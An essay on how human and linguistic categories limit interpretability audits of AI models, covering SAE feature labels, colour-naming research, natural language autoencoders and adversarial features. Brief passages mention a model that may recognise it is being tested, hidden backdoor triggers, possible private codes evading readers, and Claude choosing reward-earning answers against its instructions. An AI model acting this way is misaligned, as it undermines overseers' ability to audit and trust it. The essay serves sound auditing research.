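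Developers may be able to reduce the mismatch itself. In *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025) try to bring vision models closer to human judgments, from fine distinctions to broad categories. If this succeeds, auditors might need fewer new concepts, but only for models trained this way.

### When a label fits only the typical cases

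The texts behind an automated label are the feature's own most typical cases. If people also find those cases typical, the label will look right. The trouble starts further out. Suppose two features both have the label "deception", and we compare their activity with how good an example of deception people think each case is, all on a scale from 0 to 10:

| Case | Human rating | Feature A | Feature B |
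|---|---|---|---|
| A seller lies about a car's brakes | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| A witness leaves out a damaging fact | 7 | 5 | 1 |
| A politician quotes a misleading statistic | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| A guest praises a bad meal | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| A poker player bluffs | 3 | 1 | 8 |

Both features are equally active on the seller's lie. On the other cases, feature A is less active than the human ratings would suggest, but its activity ranks them in the same order, so its rank correlation with the ratings is 1. An auditor who wants to catch the witness and the politician can lower the activity threshold for a warning. Feature B's rank correlation is 0. Any threshold low enough to catch the witness would also flag the guest and the poker player, so no threshold will make the label fit.

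The typicality correlations that Shani and colleagues found are much closer to feature B's than to feature A's. They come from word vectors for things like fruit and furniture, so they may not apply to the features that auditors use. If they do, a label like "deception" would be reliable for outright lies but not for misleading omissions. That would be a serious weakness if developers had trained a model not to tell outright lies, because any remaining deception might be mostly of the less typical kinds.

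Auditors can check whether a feature matches a human category by asking people to rate how typical a range of cases are, then testing the feature on all of them. They should also record how much the raters disagree. If people are evenly split on whether a bluff counts as deception, a deception feature that is inactive on bluffs is no evidence that the model has an unfamiliar concept.

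## How languages divide the world differently, and what follows for naming features

Typicality ratings depend on who gives them. The word lists and ratings from the 1970s came from English speakers, and researchers usually write feature labels in English too. Other languages divide things up in their own ways. If the differences are small, an English-speaking auditor loses little by relying on English categories, but if they are large, some of the features she can't name may have an ordinary word in Korean or Russian.

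Zettersten and Lupyan (2020), in *Finding categories through words*, list studies in which languages differ in how they divide up spatial relations, time, common actions, family relations, body parts, basic shapes and colours. In *Does vocabulary help structure the mind?*, Lupyan and Zettersten argue that learning and using a language helps to create categories. They contrast this with a widespread view that people learn words by attaching them to categories they already have. If the widespread view is right, an auditor may have a category her language doesn't name and need only a phrase for it, but if Lupyan and Zettersten are right, the category may never occur to her.

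### Colour words in 110 languages

In 1969 Brent Berlin and Paul Kay proposed that the basic colour words of every language name categories from a shared set of exactly 11, and that languages acquire these in a partly fixed order. A language with only two such words, for example, would use one for white, red and yellow and the other for black, green and blue. Their evidence came from 20 languages, 17 of them written languages of industrialised societies. Kay and Regier (2003) acknowledge in *Resolving the question of color naming universals* that most of the languages were represented by a single speaker, and that all the speakers also knew English.

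Critics also objected that Berlin and Kay had judged the similarities by eye. Kay and Cook (2015), in *World Color Survey*, quote John Lucy's complaint that the investigator decides which colour a foreign category counts as. The same complaint applies to an auditor who reads a feature's top examples and picks an English word for them.

To get better evidence, fieldworkers on the World Color Survey visited an average of 24 speakers of each of 110 unwritten languages. They showed each speaker 330 colour chips, one at a time, and asked them to name the colour. Kay and Regier then found the centre of each word's range in a colour space where distance reflects how different two colours look. For each word, they measured the distance to the nearest word in every other language, and then added up all these distances.

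To find out how close the words would be by chance, they rotated each language's whole set of words around the colour wheel by a random amount. This kept the words in the same positions relative to each other but broke any match with other languages. They repeated this 1,000 times. The real languages' words were closer together than those in any of the random versions, and the survey's languages also resembled Berlin and Kay's original 20 more than expected by chance. This largely answers Lucy's objection, because the test doesn't require anyone to decide what a word means.

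The languages still differ a good deal. Most of those in the survey use one word for green and blue, and almost all lack words for pink and orange. In Berinmo, a language of Papua New Guinea, the boundaries between colour words fall in different places from the English ones. Berinmo speakers are better at telling colours apart from memory when a Berinmo boundary separates the colours, but not when an English boundary does. Kay and Cook report that Berinmo nevertheless fits the general pattern on closer analysis, though a few other languages break it.

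Some researchers think that colour words in Hanunóo, a language of the Philippines, and Zuni, a language of the United States, are partly about dryness or freshness. The survey could not have shown this because its chips differed only in colour. An audit can likewise miss any property that doesn't vary across its test inputs.

Speakers of one language don't all have the same categories either. *Hadza Color Terms Are Sparse, Diverse, and Distributed* reports that Hadzane speakers named, on average, only about half of the 23 colour tiles they saw. Across speakers, each tile received about eight different words. When tiles were grouped by the name a speaker gave them, 74% of the groups fell wholly within one of the categories common in other languages, although a group of one or two tiles could easily do so by chance. No speaker had words for all of those categories, but together they covered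 them all. Several auditors might likewise cover more categories than any one of them would.

### Complexity against accuracy

In *Efficient human-like semantic representations via the Information Bottleneck principle*, Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues (2018) explain both the similarities and the differences between languages by a trade-off between precision and simplicity. A language with a word for every shade would be very precise but need a huge vocabulary, while one with a single colour word would be simple but tell a listener nothing about which shade was meant.

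Imagine a speaker who has a colour in mind and chooses a word, from which a listener has to work out the colour. The best vocabulary is the one that minimises complexity minus $\beta$ times accuracy:

$$\mathcal{F}_\beta = I(M;W) - \beta\, I(W;Y)$$

$M$ is what the speaker has in mind, a range of similar shades. $W$ is the word, and $Y$ is the colour itself. Complexity, $I(M;W)$, is how much information the word carries about what the speaker has in mind. Accuracy, $I(W;Y)$, is how much the listener learns from the word about the colour. The number $\beta$ sets how much accuracy matters. When $\beta$ is 1 or less, a single word for everything does as well as any vocabulary. As $\beta$ grows past 1, the best vocabulary gains words until every chip has its own.

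A small example shows why some vocabularies are better than others. Suppose there are four equally common chips, two red and two blue. When a speaker has one chip in mind, the colour has a 3/4 chance of being that chip's and a 1/4 chance of being that of the other chip of the same hue. The table gives the results in bits for $\beta = 2$, and the lowest total is best.

| Vocabulary | Complexity | Accuracy | Total |
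|---|---|---|---|
| One word for all four chips | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One word for the reds, one for the blues | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Two words, each for one red and one blue | 1 | 0.19 | 0.62 |
| A word for each chip | 2 | 1.19 | −0.38 |

The two-word vocabularies are equally complex, but the one that groups similar colours gives the listener five times as much information. Using a separate word for each of the four chips becomes worthwhile only when $\beta$ is above about 5.3.

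Zaslavsky and colleagues applied this account to the 110 survey languages and American English. For each language, they found the value of $\beta$ at which it came closest to the best possible vocabulary. They used some of the languages to estimate how often people need to talk about each colour, and tested the account on the others. The average shortfall was 0.18, compared with 0.70 for a similar account that measured complexity by counting words. The real vocabularies also resembled the ideal ones, with an average difference of 0.18 on a scale where 0 means identical, compared with 0.47 for the rival account. So a single number, $\beta$, describes most of the variation between these languages. It represents how much extra complexity a vocabulary takes on to be more precise.

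The attested systems are therefore a small and structured part of what is possible. The small share is expected, since there are far more ways to group 330 chips than there are languages. The structure is the more important finding, because languages need not lie close to the best trade-off. *Semantic categories of artifacts and animals reflect efficient coding* (2019) extends the account beyond colour and finds that it captures parts of how languages build up their animal names.

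Efficiency here depends on the measure of similarity, as does the compression score that Shani and colleagues applied to language models. Zaslavsky and colleagues based their measure on human colour perception, so their account extends to models only as far as models represent the same things as similar.

Artificial networks can develop human-like vocabularies when they have to communicate. In *Communicating artificial neural networks develop efficient color-naming systems*, Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2021) trained networks to play a game in which they used signals to tell colours apart. The networks' colour vocabularies balanced complexity and accuracy much as human ones do. This balance depended on the signals being discrete, as words are. Chaabouni and colleagues conclude that efficient naming is a general property of communication with discrete signals and doesn't require human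 biology.

That is encouraging for the view that models and people share categories. But a language model has to produce discrete words, while its activations are continuous, so the pressure that made the networks' vocabularies human-like may act much more on a model's output than on the internal features that audits examine.

### Different names, similar judgments

Russian has no single everyday word for blue. Speakers have to choose between *goluboy*, for lighter blues, and *siniy*, for darker ones. Winawer, Witthoft and colleagues (2007), in *Russian blues reveal effects of language on color discrimination*, tested whether this distinction affects how quickly people tell blues apart. Participants saw one blue square above two others and pressed a key to show which of the two matched it.

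When the two shades were close, Russian speakers took an average of 1,164 milliseconds if the wrong square belonged to the other Russian category, and 1,288 if it belonged to the same one. This 124-millisecond advantage disappeared when they had to rehearse a string of digits silently, but not when they had to remember a spatial pattern. English speakers showed no advantage. Winawer and colleagues concluded that people use language even in a simple perceptual task. But in the condition that produced the advantage, Russian speakers were also less accurate when the wrong square belonged to the other category (87% correct, compared with 93% when it belonged to the same one). Winawer and colleagues think a trade of accuracy for speed can't explain their results, but faster responses that are more often wrong are weak evidence of sharper discrimination.

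Martinovic, Paramei and MacInnes (2020), in *Russian blues reveal the limits of language influencing colour discrimination*, repeated the task with more trials for each pair of shades. Russian speakers were faster across the boundary between light blue and green, but not across the one between the two blues. Martinovic and colleagues suspect that darker blues are harder to tell apart on a light background, which would have slowed some within-category comparisons in the earlier study. Their monitor could show only 15 of the original 20 shades, so this wasn't an exact replication, but the result leaves the original effect in doubt.

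Winawer and colleagues' 2007 study also has a result that matters more for labels. Russian speakers sorted the 20 shades into *goluboy* and *siniy*, and English speakers sorted them into light blue and dark blue. The average boundary fell at shade 8.7 for the Russian speakers and 8.6 for the English speakers, so English speakers drew the Russian distinction in almost the same place using two-word phrases. Some of this agreement may come from the range of shades on offer, since anyone asked to divide a range in two may cut it near the middle. Martinovic and colleagues found that the Russian boundary moved when lighter or darker shades came up more often, though it was sharper than the English one.

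Everyday objects show a similar pattern. In 1999 Barbara Malt and colleagues reported that speakers of English, Spanish and Chinese differed considerably in how they named 60 containers, such as bottles and jars, but much less in which ones they judged to be similar. So people's words can be a poor guide to the groupings they are able to see.

Other languages divide up actions along lines that English speakers rarely think about. Soonja Choi and Melissa Bowerman compared how English and Korean speakers describe placing objects. English speakers mostly choose between "in" and "on". Korean speakers use the verb *kkita* for fitting things together tightly, whether they are putting a ring on a finger or a cassette in its case. They use other verbs for looser placement, such as putting an apple in a bowl.

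### Names and learning

The Russian and container studies suggest that people can recognise distinctions their language doesn't name. But an auditor first has to think of a distinction, and names seem to help with that. Zettersten and Lupyan had English speakers sort three-coloured circles into boxes A and B, and told them after each attempt whether they were right. One colour always predicted the right box, while each of the other two did so 75% of the time.

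Half the participants saw colours that were easy to name, such as blue and orange, and the other half saw colours that were hard to name. In a large online survey, about 80% of people had called the easy blue "blue", but only 7% had used "mustard", the most common name for one of the hard colours.

When the colours were easy to name, participants sorted 84.0% of the circles correctly over 24 trials, compared with 67.7% when they were hard to name. Guessing would give 50%. A repeat with different key colours gave 82.7% and 75.0%. Easily named colours also tend to be more vivid, so Zettersten and Lupyan later chose colours that differed less in vividness, and the effect remained. One of their last experiments used the same shapes for everyone and changed only their rotation, which made them easier or harder to name. The difference there was 0.46 standard deviations, about half as large as in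 the other experiments with shapes. Names probably help, but other differences between the materials may have inflated some of the results.

Most people also learned the categories that relied on hard-to-name colours. In the first two experiments together, 34 of the 50 participants given these colours got at least six of the last eight circles right, compared with 48 of the 50 given easy-to-name ones. Zettersten et al. (2023) found that the effect was smaller in children than in adults. Children who knew words for the difficult colours were better at learning categories that depended on them, though they may also have been more advanced in other ways.

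A person who reads 40 texts to work out what a feature responds to has a similar task, though usually no one tells her whether each guess is right. If the experimental results apply to her, she will tend to find the pattern sooner when English has a short name for it. "It's about blue" comes to mind more easily than "it's about that dull yellowish colour". We can't tell from the experiments whether a language model that writes labels has the same tendency.

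### Features in multilingual models

Language models learn from many languages, so their features need not follow the categories of any one language. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) compared the SAE features active on the same content in English, Russian and Serbian. The test used 300 sentences, along with paraphrases. People write Serbian in two alphabets, so researchers can change the script without changing the language.

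The overlap between two versions of a sentence is the number of features active on both divided by the number active on either. It averaged 0.39 across languages, scripts and wordings. If each version activates 100 features, about 56 are active on both. Many features therefore seem to respond to meaning rather than to a particular language. The other 44 need not be specific to one language, since paraphrasing a sentence also changes which features are active. According to the paper, an automated label does not show whether a feature tracks its concept equally well in every language.

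Some features belong mainly to one language. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) found many of them, mostly in the middle to late layers. These features affect which language a model writes in, and researchers can use them to identify a text's language about as well as with fastText, a standard tool.

Some language-specific features represent concepts that speakers of other languages also have. For example, "text in Korean" is a good English description of a feature that is active only on Korean text. A feature can also be shared between languages but lack a simple name in one of them. A feature for tight fit could be active on *kkita* in Korean and on "wedge" and "snap into place" in English, even though English has no everyday verb for everything it covers. The number of language-specific features is therefore a poor guide to how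 many features are hard to describe in an auditor's own language.

Both of these studies varied the language the model read. Auditors would also like to know whether a feature gets a different label when the labeller writes in Korean instead of English, and whether the Korean label predicts the feature's activity better. A brief search found no study of this. It would be fairly cheap to run, because current language models can write labels in many languages.

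### How deep the gaps are

Cross-linguistic variation supports two different conclusions about audits. One is that an audit in a single language has gaps that another language could fill. Suppose a feature is active whenever one thing fits tightly with another, and the auditor labels it "putting one thing in another":

| Text | Feature | What the English label predicts | Everyday Korean verb |
|---|---|---|---|
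| A cassette goes in its case | Active | Active | *kkita* |
| A ring goes on a finger | Active | Inactive | *kkita* |
| An apple goes in a bowl | Inactive | Active | A different verb |
| A cup goes on a table | Inactive | Inactive | A different verb |

The label is right on two of the four texts, which is no better than chance. A Korean speaker who labeled the feature *kkita* would be right on all four.

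The other conclusion is that the gaps are easy to close. Once someone suggests "fits tightly", the English-speaking auditor will understand the feature as well as the Korean speaker does. The findings on containers and the two Russian blues also support this, because people with different words still made similar judgments.

The evidence fits both conclusions if they concern different stages of an audit. People seem able to understand most distinctions that other languages name, so missing words rarely stop an auditor from following a good description, but they do make her less likely to think of it herself. This supports the modest version of the argument for a limit, in which auditors report the groupings that come to mind first. A possible remedy is to have people or models label important features in several unrelated languages and to test the labels wherever they disagree.

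That remedy would not cover categories that no language names. Every category in the cross-linguistic studies has a word in some language, so researchers know in advance that people can learn it. These categories are useful for testing audits, but they are a biased sample of what a model might contain. The agreement between speakers of different languages also depends on senses and needs that all people share. A vision model that groups animals with cages doesn't share them, and a translator could not help name its categories.

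## How much of a model's internal state can be put into words

Even with words from every human language, an auditor would still have to fit a model's activity into a label or a few paragraphs. Researchers can measure part of the information this loses. They test a short label by how well it predicts when a feature is active, and a longer text by how well a second model can rebuild the activation from it. A description can do well on either test and still be misleading.

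### What a label score measures

Ronge and colleagues describe a version of label scoring in which a language model predicts a feature's activity from its label, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and real activity. A wrong label can still score well if it leads to similar predictions to the right label on most of the test passages.

High label scores are common among features that are easy to study. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) sampled 10,000 of the roughly one million features in an SAE trained on Google's small Gemma 2 2B model. They excluded features that were rarely active and features that often stopped activating when they shortened the passage to about 20 tokens. Of the 2,061 that remained, 1,347 (65%) had label scores of at least 0.9. The 7,939 excluded features may well be harder to label, since a rarely active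 feature offers few examples and one that depends on a long context is hard to sum up in a phrase.

A label can also describe when a feature is active without describing what it does. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) used the model's weights, rather than example texts, to work out which words each feature makes more likely. They counted a feature as "semantic" if its ten most favoured words were similar in spelling and meaning and it had little effect on other words. On average, 24% of features in Gemma 2 2B and 26% in the larger Gemma 2 9B met this definition. These figures depend on cut-offs that Liu and Deng set at the median of one layer, so they don't measure the share of features people could name.

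Some features act by changing which parts of the text the model attends to next. When Liu and Deng removed such features, attention usually changed many times more than when they removed comparable features. A label based on example texts omits this role, though an English phrase might describe it well.

### Passages that people can't tell apart

A feature with a good label may still be inactive on many passages that the label fits. Tian and colleagues measured this without relying on labels. They gave a language model 15 passages that activated a feature and had it write ten more like them. They call the share of new passages that also activated the feature its *sensitivity*. If a feature for harmful requests had a sensitivity of 0.5, an auditor who relied on it would miss half of the requests that closely resemble the ones she had read.

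Most features did well, but 82 of the 1,347 with high label scores had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, including 23 at 0.2 or less. To test whether the new passages were poor imitations, annotators compared passages with a feature's real examples without knowing where each passage came from. They rated 79% of the new passages that had failed to activate the feature as indistinguishable from the real examples, compared with 83% of passages that had activated it. At least one annotator was also an author of the paper, but the blinding reduces the risk of bias.

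Some features separate passages that look the same to people. The model may be drawing distinctions that people don't notice, but a flaw in the SAE could have the same effect. Average sensitivity was between 0.92 and 0.94 in SAEs with 65,000 features and between 0.85 and 0.87 in those with a million. All of these SAEs describe the same layer of the same model, and training a bigger one doesn't change the model's categories, so at least part of the problem comes from the SAE.

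Tian and colleagues also tried giving the language model automated labels along with the examples when it wrote new passages. These passages activated the features less often than passages written from the examples alone, apparently because some labels were too general or imprecise.

### Five features for coffee

Ronge and colleagues found misleading feature labels in Llama 3.1. A feature that responds to coffins was labelled "references to coffee", but it seems to track the letters "coff". When they asked Llama to continue a sentence about five people lowering something at a funeral, it normally wrote about a coffin. With the feature turned down, it used words like "casket" instead. A feature labelled "Morocco" was also active on "morsel" and "morals".

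Five features in a single layer had labels about coffee, including "references to cafés and coffee culture" and "references to drinks, particularly wine and coffee". Ronge and colleagues wrote ten words or phrases to suit each label and measured how strongly all five features responded. The feature with the matching label responded most strongly on only two of the five lists. The drinks feature was inactive on the word "coffee" alone but active on "cup of poison". It seems to respond to whatever follows phrases like "cup of" and "drank".

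Ronge and colleagues picked these cases to test the method, so the cases don't show how often labels fail. In each one, though, ordinary English has a better description than the one the labeller chose. These mistakes support the modest version of the argument for a limit, which is that labellers settle for a familiar grouping.

### Why larger dictionaries draw different lines

The overlap between the coffee features may come from *feature splitting*. When researchers train a larger SAE on the same activations, one broad feature often becomes several narrow ones. Ronge and colleagues recount that a Claude 3 Sonnet SAE with about 1 million features had one for San Francisco, the SAE with 4 million had two, and the SAE with 34 million had eleven.

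A small example shows why this happens. Suppose a model represents texts about the Golden Gate Bridge as (1, 0.6) and texts about San Francisco fog as (1, −0.6). The first number is what they share, and the second is what distinguishes them. Training an SAE penalises both the squared error and the total feature activity. If the penalty on activity is 0.5 per unit, three possible dictionaries compare as follows for either kind of text:

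| Features in the dictionary | Squared error | Total activity | Total penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| "San Francisco" only | 0.36 | 1 | 0.86 |
| "San Francisco", plus one for each distinguishing detail | 0 | 1.6 | 0.80 |
| "Golden Gate Bridge" and "San Francisco fog" | 0 | 1.17 | 0.58 |

The SAE learns "San Francisco" if it can learn only one feature. If it can learn more, it does best with the two narrow features instead of this general one, because it can then describe each text with a single feature.

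The same pressure can damage a general feature that survives. Tian and colleagues describe *absorption*, in which a feature for mathematics stops activating on algebra because a narrower algebra feature activates there instead. The label "mathematics" then has an exception that a reader would not guess.

Feature splitting complicates any comparison with the basic level, because how general an SAE's features are depends heavily on how many entries the researchers gave it. If an auditor finds features for eleven aspects of San Francisco but none for the city as a whole, she can't conclude that the model lacks the concept of San Francisco.

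### How many concepts people and labellers use

Researchers studying image classifiers had already found that labels depend heavily on the examples used to assign them. For *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (2023), Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues labelled 123 neurons of one classifier twice, each time using a different collection of annotated pictures. Sixty neurons got very different labels, including one labelled "pool table" with the first collection and "horse" with the second. The researchers also used each collection to compute vectors for the same 32 concepts. The two vectors for each concept pointed in nearly unrelated directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.078, where 1 means the same direction. The vectors still detected their concepts reasonably well.

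Ramaswamy and colleagues also asked 125 people to use explanations of different lengths. Participants recognised 72% of the relevant concepts in a picture when the explanation used 8 concepts, and 57% when it used 32. Most wanted no more than 32. The paper calls 32 an upper bound, but this rests largely on people's stated preferences, and participants still recognised more than half of the concepts at that length. Even so, Sonnet's largest dictionary can have a few hundred features active on a single token. An auditor who reads only the 30 that look most relevant has to decide what is relevant, and it is easier to see that a feature is relevant when its label is familiar.

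Language models now write most labels, and they may draw on a narrower range of concepts than people do. Parikh (2026), in *The One-Word Census*, asked 105 language models to name one member of each of 96 categories, usually eight times per category. Asked for a tree, the models answered "oak" 95% of the time. In a survey of American undergraduates from around 2004, only 31% named oak first.

Parikh compared the two groups by their effective number of answers, which is roughly how many equally popular answers would be just as varied. Across 14 categories, with one vote per model, the models had 2.2 effective answers and the students had 8.9. The comparison isn't exact, because the students listed as many members as they could and Parikh counted only the first. Many of the models also come from the same few companies, so they are less independent than the 105 students. But the gap is large,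 and Parikh found that the same answers dominated when models could reply at any length.

Automated labellers may be similarly narrow. This is an inference, since Parikh didn't ask the models to label features. A labeller also has examples to guide it, whereas a model asked for a tree can name any tree. A narrow range would matter most when several labels fit the examples equally well, as "deception" and "a statement that conflicts with earlier text" did. A second model might then pick the same label as the first, and auditors could mistake the agreement for confirmation. Asking for a less obvious label might not help much, since 44% of the answers were "durian" when Parikh asked 44 models for an unusual fruit.

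### How a natural language autoencoder learns to write

Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) can use several paragraphs where a label has a few words. Both of the language models in an NLA start as copies of the model under study: the *verbaliser*, which writes the text, and the *reconstructor*, which rebuilds the activation from it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues train them together while the original model stays fixed:

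1. They run ordinary text through the original model and record the activation $h$ at one layer, usually about two-thirds of the way through.
2. The verbaliser receives $h$ in place of one token of its prompt and writes a text $z$ of up to about 500 tokens.
3. The reconstructor reads only $z$ and produces an estimate $R(z)$ of the activation.
4. Training adjusts the reconstructor to reduce its error, and makes the verbaliser more likely to write texts that lead to small errors.

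The loss is the average squared distance between the original activation and the estimate. Comparing it with the loss from always guessing the average activation $\bar{h}$ gives the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - R(z)\rVert^2 \qquad \text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar{h}\rVert^2}$$

The loss does not require $z$ to be readable, and an untrained verbaliser writes nonsense because it has never been given an activation in place of a word. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore begin with a *warm start*. Claude Opus 4.5 reads snippets of text (about 500,000, according to the essay *How robust are natural language autoencoders*) and summarises what a language model would probably be "thinking about" at the end of each one. The verbaliser learns to produce these summaries from the matching activations, and the reconstructor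 learns to produce the activations from the summaries.

The instructions to Claude suggest kinds of things to mention, such as unfinished grammar, genre, tone and the direction of an argument. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that these suggestions steer what Claude mentions and introduce unknown biases. They used mostly ordinary documents rather than chats, hoping to make the biases more benign, but did not study the biases carefully.

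After the warm start, FVE is usually between 0.3 and 0.4. Joint training raises it to between 0.6 and 0.8, while a penalty discourages the verbaliser from drifting too far from how it wrote at the start. In early experiments without the warm start, some NLAs came to write garbled text even as their FVE rose. Good reconstruction therefore doesn't guarantee readable prose, which depends on the warm start and the penalty.

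### What the texts get right

The verbaliser and reconstructor could in principle develop a private code that carries information in the order of paragraphs or odd word choices rather than in what the text says. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by rewriting the verbaliser's texts before passing them to the reconstructor. Paraphrasing the texts, shuffling their points or translating them into French lowered FVE only slightly, and the drop didn't grow during training. Cutting them to two or three sentences lowered FVE substantially, as expected if the details carry information.

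These tests make a code based on wording or order unlikely, but they can't rule out one based on meaning. If "a solemn royal ceremony" had come to stand for some unrelated state of the model, its French translation would stand for that state too.

Individual claims in the texts are often false. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*. In the source, the real name of the performer Jonn Hart is Di'Jonn Grizzell. The NLA's text is correctly about someone's real name, but the names in it are Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell.

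Lek and colleagues found that the source text contradicted or failed to support 76% to 93% of the claims generated by four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models. These figures may overstate the problem, because an accurate description of what a model predicts will come next could count as unsupported. The NLAs' texts were still informative, since a language model that saw only an NLA's text could pick the real continuation of the source from ten candidates at least 96% of the time.

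It isn't clear whether more training makes false or unsupported claims more common. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat in their Claude NLAs. Lek and colleagues repeated the method on three smaller open models and found that unsupported claims became more common as FVE rose.

The themes in an NLA's texts are more reliable than the details. One NLA's text for a passage about Korean historical records named a particular chronicle that the passage didn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred in the texts for neighbouring tokens. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) recommends reading the texts for themes and looking for independent confirmation.

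Auditors learn to discount odd details that change from one token to the next. This is sensible, but it could make unfamiliar concepts harder to find. A recurring theme such as "legal document" is easy to recognise, but if a model were in a state that English describes badly, the text describing that state might express it as one of these changing details.

In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) reduced false claims by rewarding statements that a language model could verify against the source. When they applied the reward throughout training, the texts became vague and full of hedges, so they used it only for the last 50 steps. The reward works only for claims about what the model has read, not for claims about what it intends.

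Some evidence connects the texts to the model's processing. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 for an odd number when its instructions indicated that even numbers earned a reward. It nearly always gave an even one. They then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA's text and used the reconstructor to turn both versions into activations. Adding the difference to Claude's activation made it give odd numbers much more often, consistent with the change in wording. The original result was sensitive to small changes in the set-up.

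NLA texts can also contain information that a model doesn't report when asked. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to estimate a blogger's age, the period of a book, and the native language of someone writing in English. With almost every phrasing of the question, Qwen was more accurate when it read NLA texts than when it read the original document. Its activations apparently held information that it didn't use in its answers. Age, period and native language are familiar categories, so the test couldn't show whether an NLA can describe an unfamiliar one.

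### What a reconstruction score leaves open

A high FVE shows that a text carries enough information for the reconstructor to get close to the right activation, but not that the text describes the activation correctly. Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a sentence can pick out an activation while giving a false account of what it does, much as "the man drinking champagne" can pick out the right guest even if he is drinking water.

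Chalnev, who independently developed a similar method, offers some evidence for this distinction. According to *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Chalnev's texts were enough to pick out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but simple linear classifiers sorted the same activations into categories better than the system that wrote the texts did.

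Different descriptions can also score about equally well on reconstruction. Lek and colleagues cite a study in which Zhang and Turner gave NLAs different warm starts and got similar reconstruction from texts that differed in plausibility. As with SAEs, reconstruction doesn't fully determine the description, so the warm start can influence which one the NLA learns.

FVE is also an average over everything that varies in the activations, so it can hide a small but important omission. Suppose 0.1% of the variance reflects whether the model recognises that it is being tested. An NLA could lose that information completely, and its FVE would fall only from 0.750 to 0.749.

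Some informative statements earn no reward. In Lek and colleagues' example, an activation is equally likely to point up, down, left or right. The text "left or right" rules out half the possibilities, but the reconstructor must give a single answer, and left and right cancel out. Its average squared error is 2 whatever it answers, the same as with no text. Similarly, if a model represented strong agreement and strong disagreement as opposite directions, a verbaliser would get no reward for writing that the model had a strong opinion unless it also identified which one. Lek and colleagues' alternative, Flow-NLA, rewards texts for helping to remove noise from a blurred copy of the activation, so partial information earns some reward. On three models, its texts became more informative with a smaller rise in unsupported claims.

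Bazzani and Mossing found that NLA texts got better at revealing a book's period and the method behind a mathematical answer during the first 100 training steps, then got worse even though reconstruction kept improving. They suggest that the verbaliser replaced this information with material that helped the reconstructor more.

An FVE between 0.6 and 0.8 leaves 20% to 40% of the variance unexplained, but this isn't a measure of what language cannot express. Some of it may be noise, and some may be detail from a long document that doesn't fit in 500 tokens. The reconstructor may also reconstruct the state poorly even from an accurate text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that FVE rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of training steps, so the published figures partly reflect when they stopped training.

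The rest may include concepts that nobody has named. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that some information may be "unverbalizable". For example, a model with a hidden trigger for bad behaviour may be unable to state the trigger, even though other tools can detect it. Longer texts could help narrow down the explanations. If the missing part were detail, or groupings that need a long phrase, FVE should rise. If FVE stayed flat, noise, a weak reconstructor or unverbalizable information would all become more likely. Even then, the missing part would matter to an audit only if it affected what the model does.

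An unfamiliar concept could also be hidden in the part that FVE counts as explained. Suppose a model groups documents by a mixture of punctuation, sentence length and word choice that has no name. The verbaliser was first trained to imitate Claude's summaries and is penalised for moving away from them, so it might describe this state as "formal legal tone" every time. The reconstructor would learn which activation usually goes with that phrase, and FVE would be high. An auditor reading this description would expect the model to treat all formal legal documents alike. She would find the mistake only by testing documents that sound formal but lack that mixture.

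## Whether the undescribed part drives behaviour

An auditor can safely ignore a pattern missing from her description if it has no effect on what the model does. If it does affect behaviour, she needs to know why it is missing. People may have no concept for it, or someone may have left a familiar concept off the list. Only the first explanation would show that human categories limit the audit.

### Patterns people cannot see

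A change too small for a person to notice can make an image classifier give a confident wrong answer. In one well-known case, a classifier labelled a slightly altered picture of a panda as a gibbon with 99.3% confidence. Researchers call such pictures *adversarial examples*. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that these errors happen because classifiers rely on patterns that predict the right answer but that people can't see. Many researchers had assumed that the cause was a malfunction.

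Suppose there are two classes, with labels $y = 1$ and $y = -1$, and $f(x)$ measures how strongly a pattern is present in picture $x$. The pattern is *useful* if it tends to go with the right label, and *robust* if it still does after the most damaging small change $\delta$ that someone could make to the picture:

$$\text{useful: } \mathbb{E}[y f(x)] > 0 \qquad \text{robust: } \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta}\, y f(x+\delta)\Big] > 0$$

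A faint texture that scores 0.3 on the first measure is useful, but it is not robust if a tiny change can lower that score by 0.5.

To find out whether such patterns are enough to recognise real objects, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that looks completely mislabelled:

1. Take a photograph, say of a dog, and choose a label for it at random, such as "cat".
2. Alter the photograph very slightly until an ordinary classifier calls it a cat. A person still sees a dog.
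3. Store the altered photograph with the label "cat", and do the same for the whole training set.
4. Train a new classifier on these pictures, then test it on unaltered photographs with their correct labels.

In a second version they chose the wrong label by a fixed rule, so that every dog might become a horse.

| Training pictures | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on a restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
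| Originals | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, with random labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, with labels wrong by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so guessing would give 10% accuracy. The fixed rule is the more convincing test. With random labels, the alterations may have added faint traces of visible shapes, which would account for a little of the accuracy. Under the fixed rule, a classifier that learned from visible shapes would call real dogs horses and nearly always be wrong, so the 43.7% accuracy must have come from something else.

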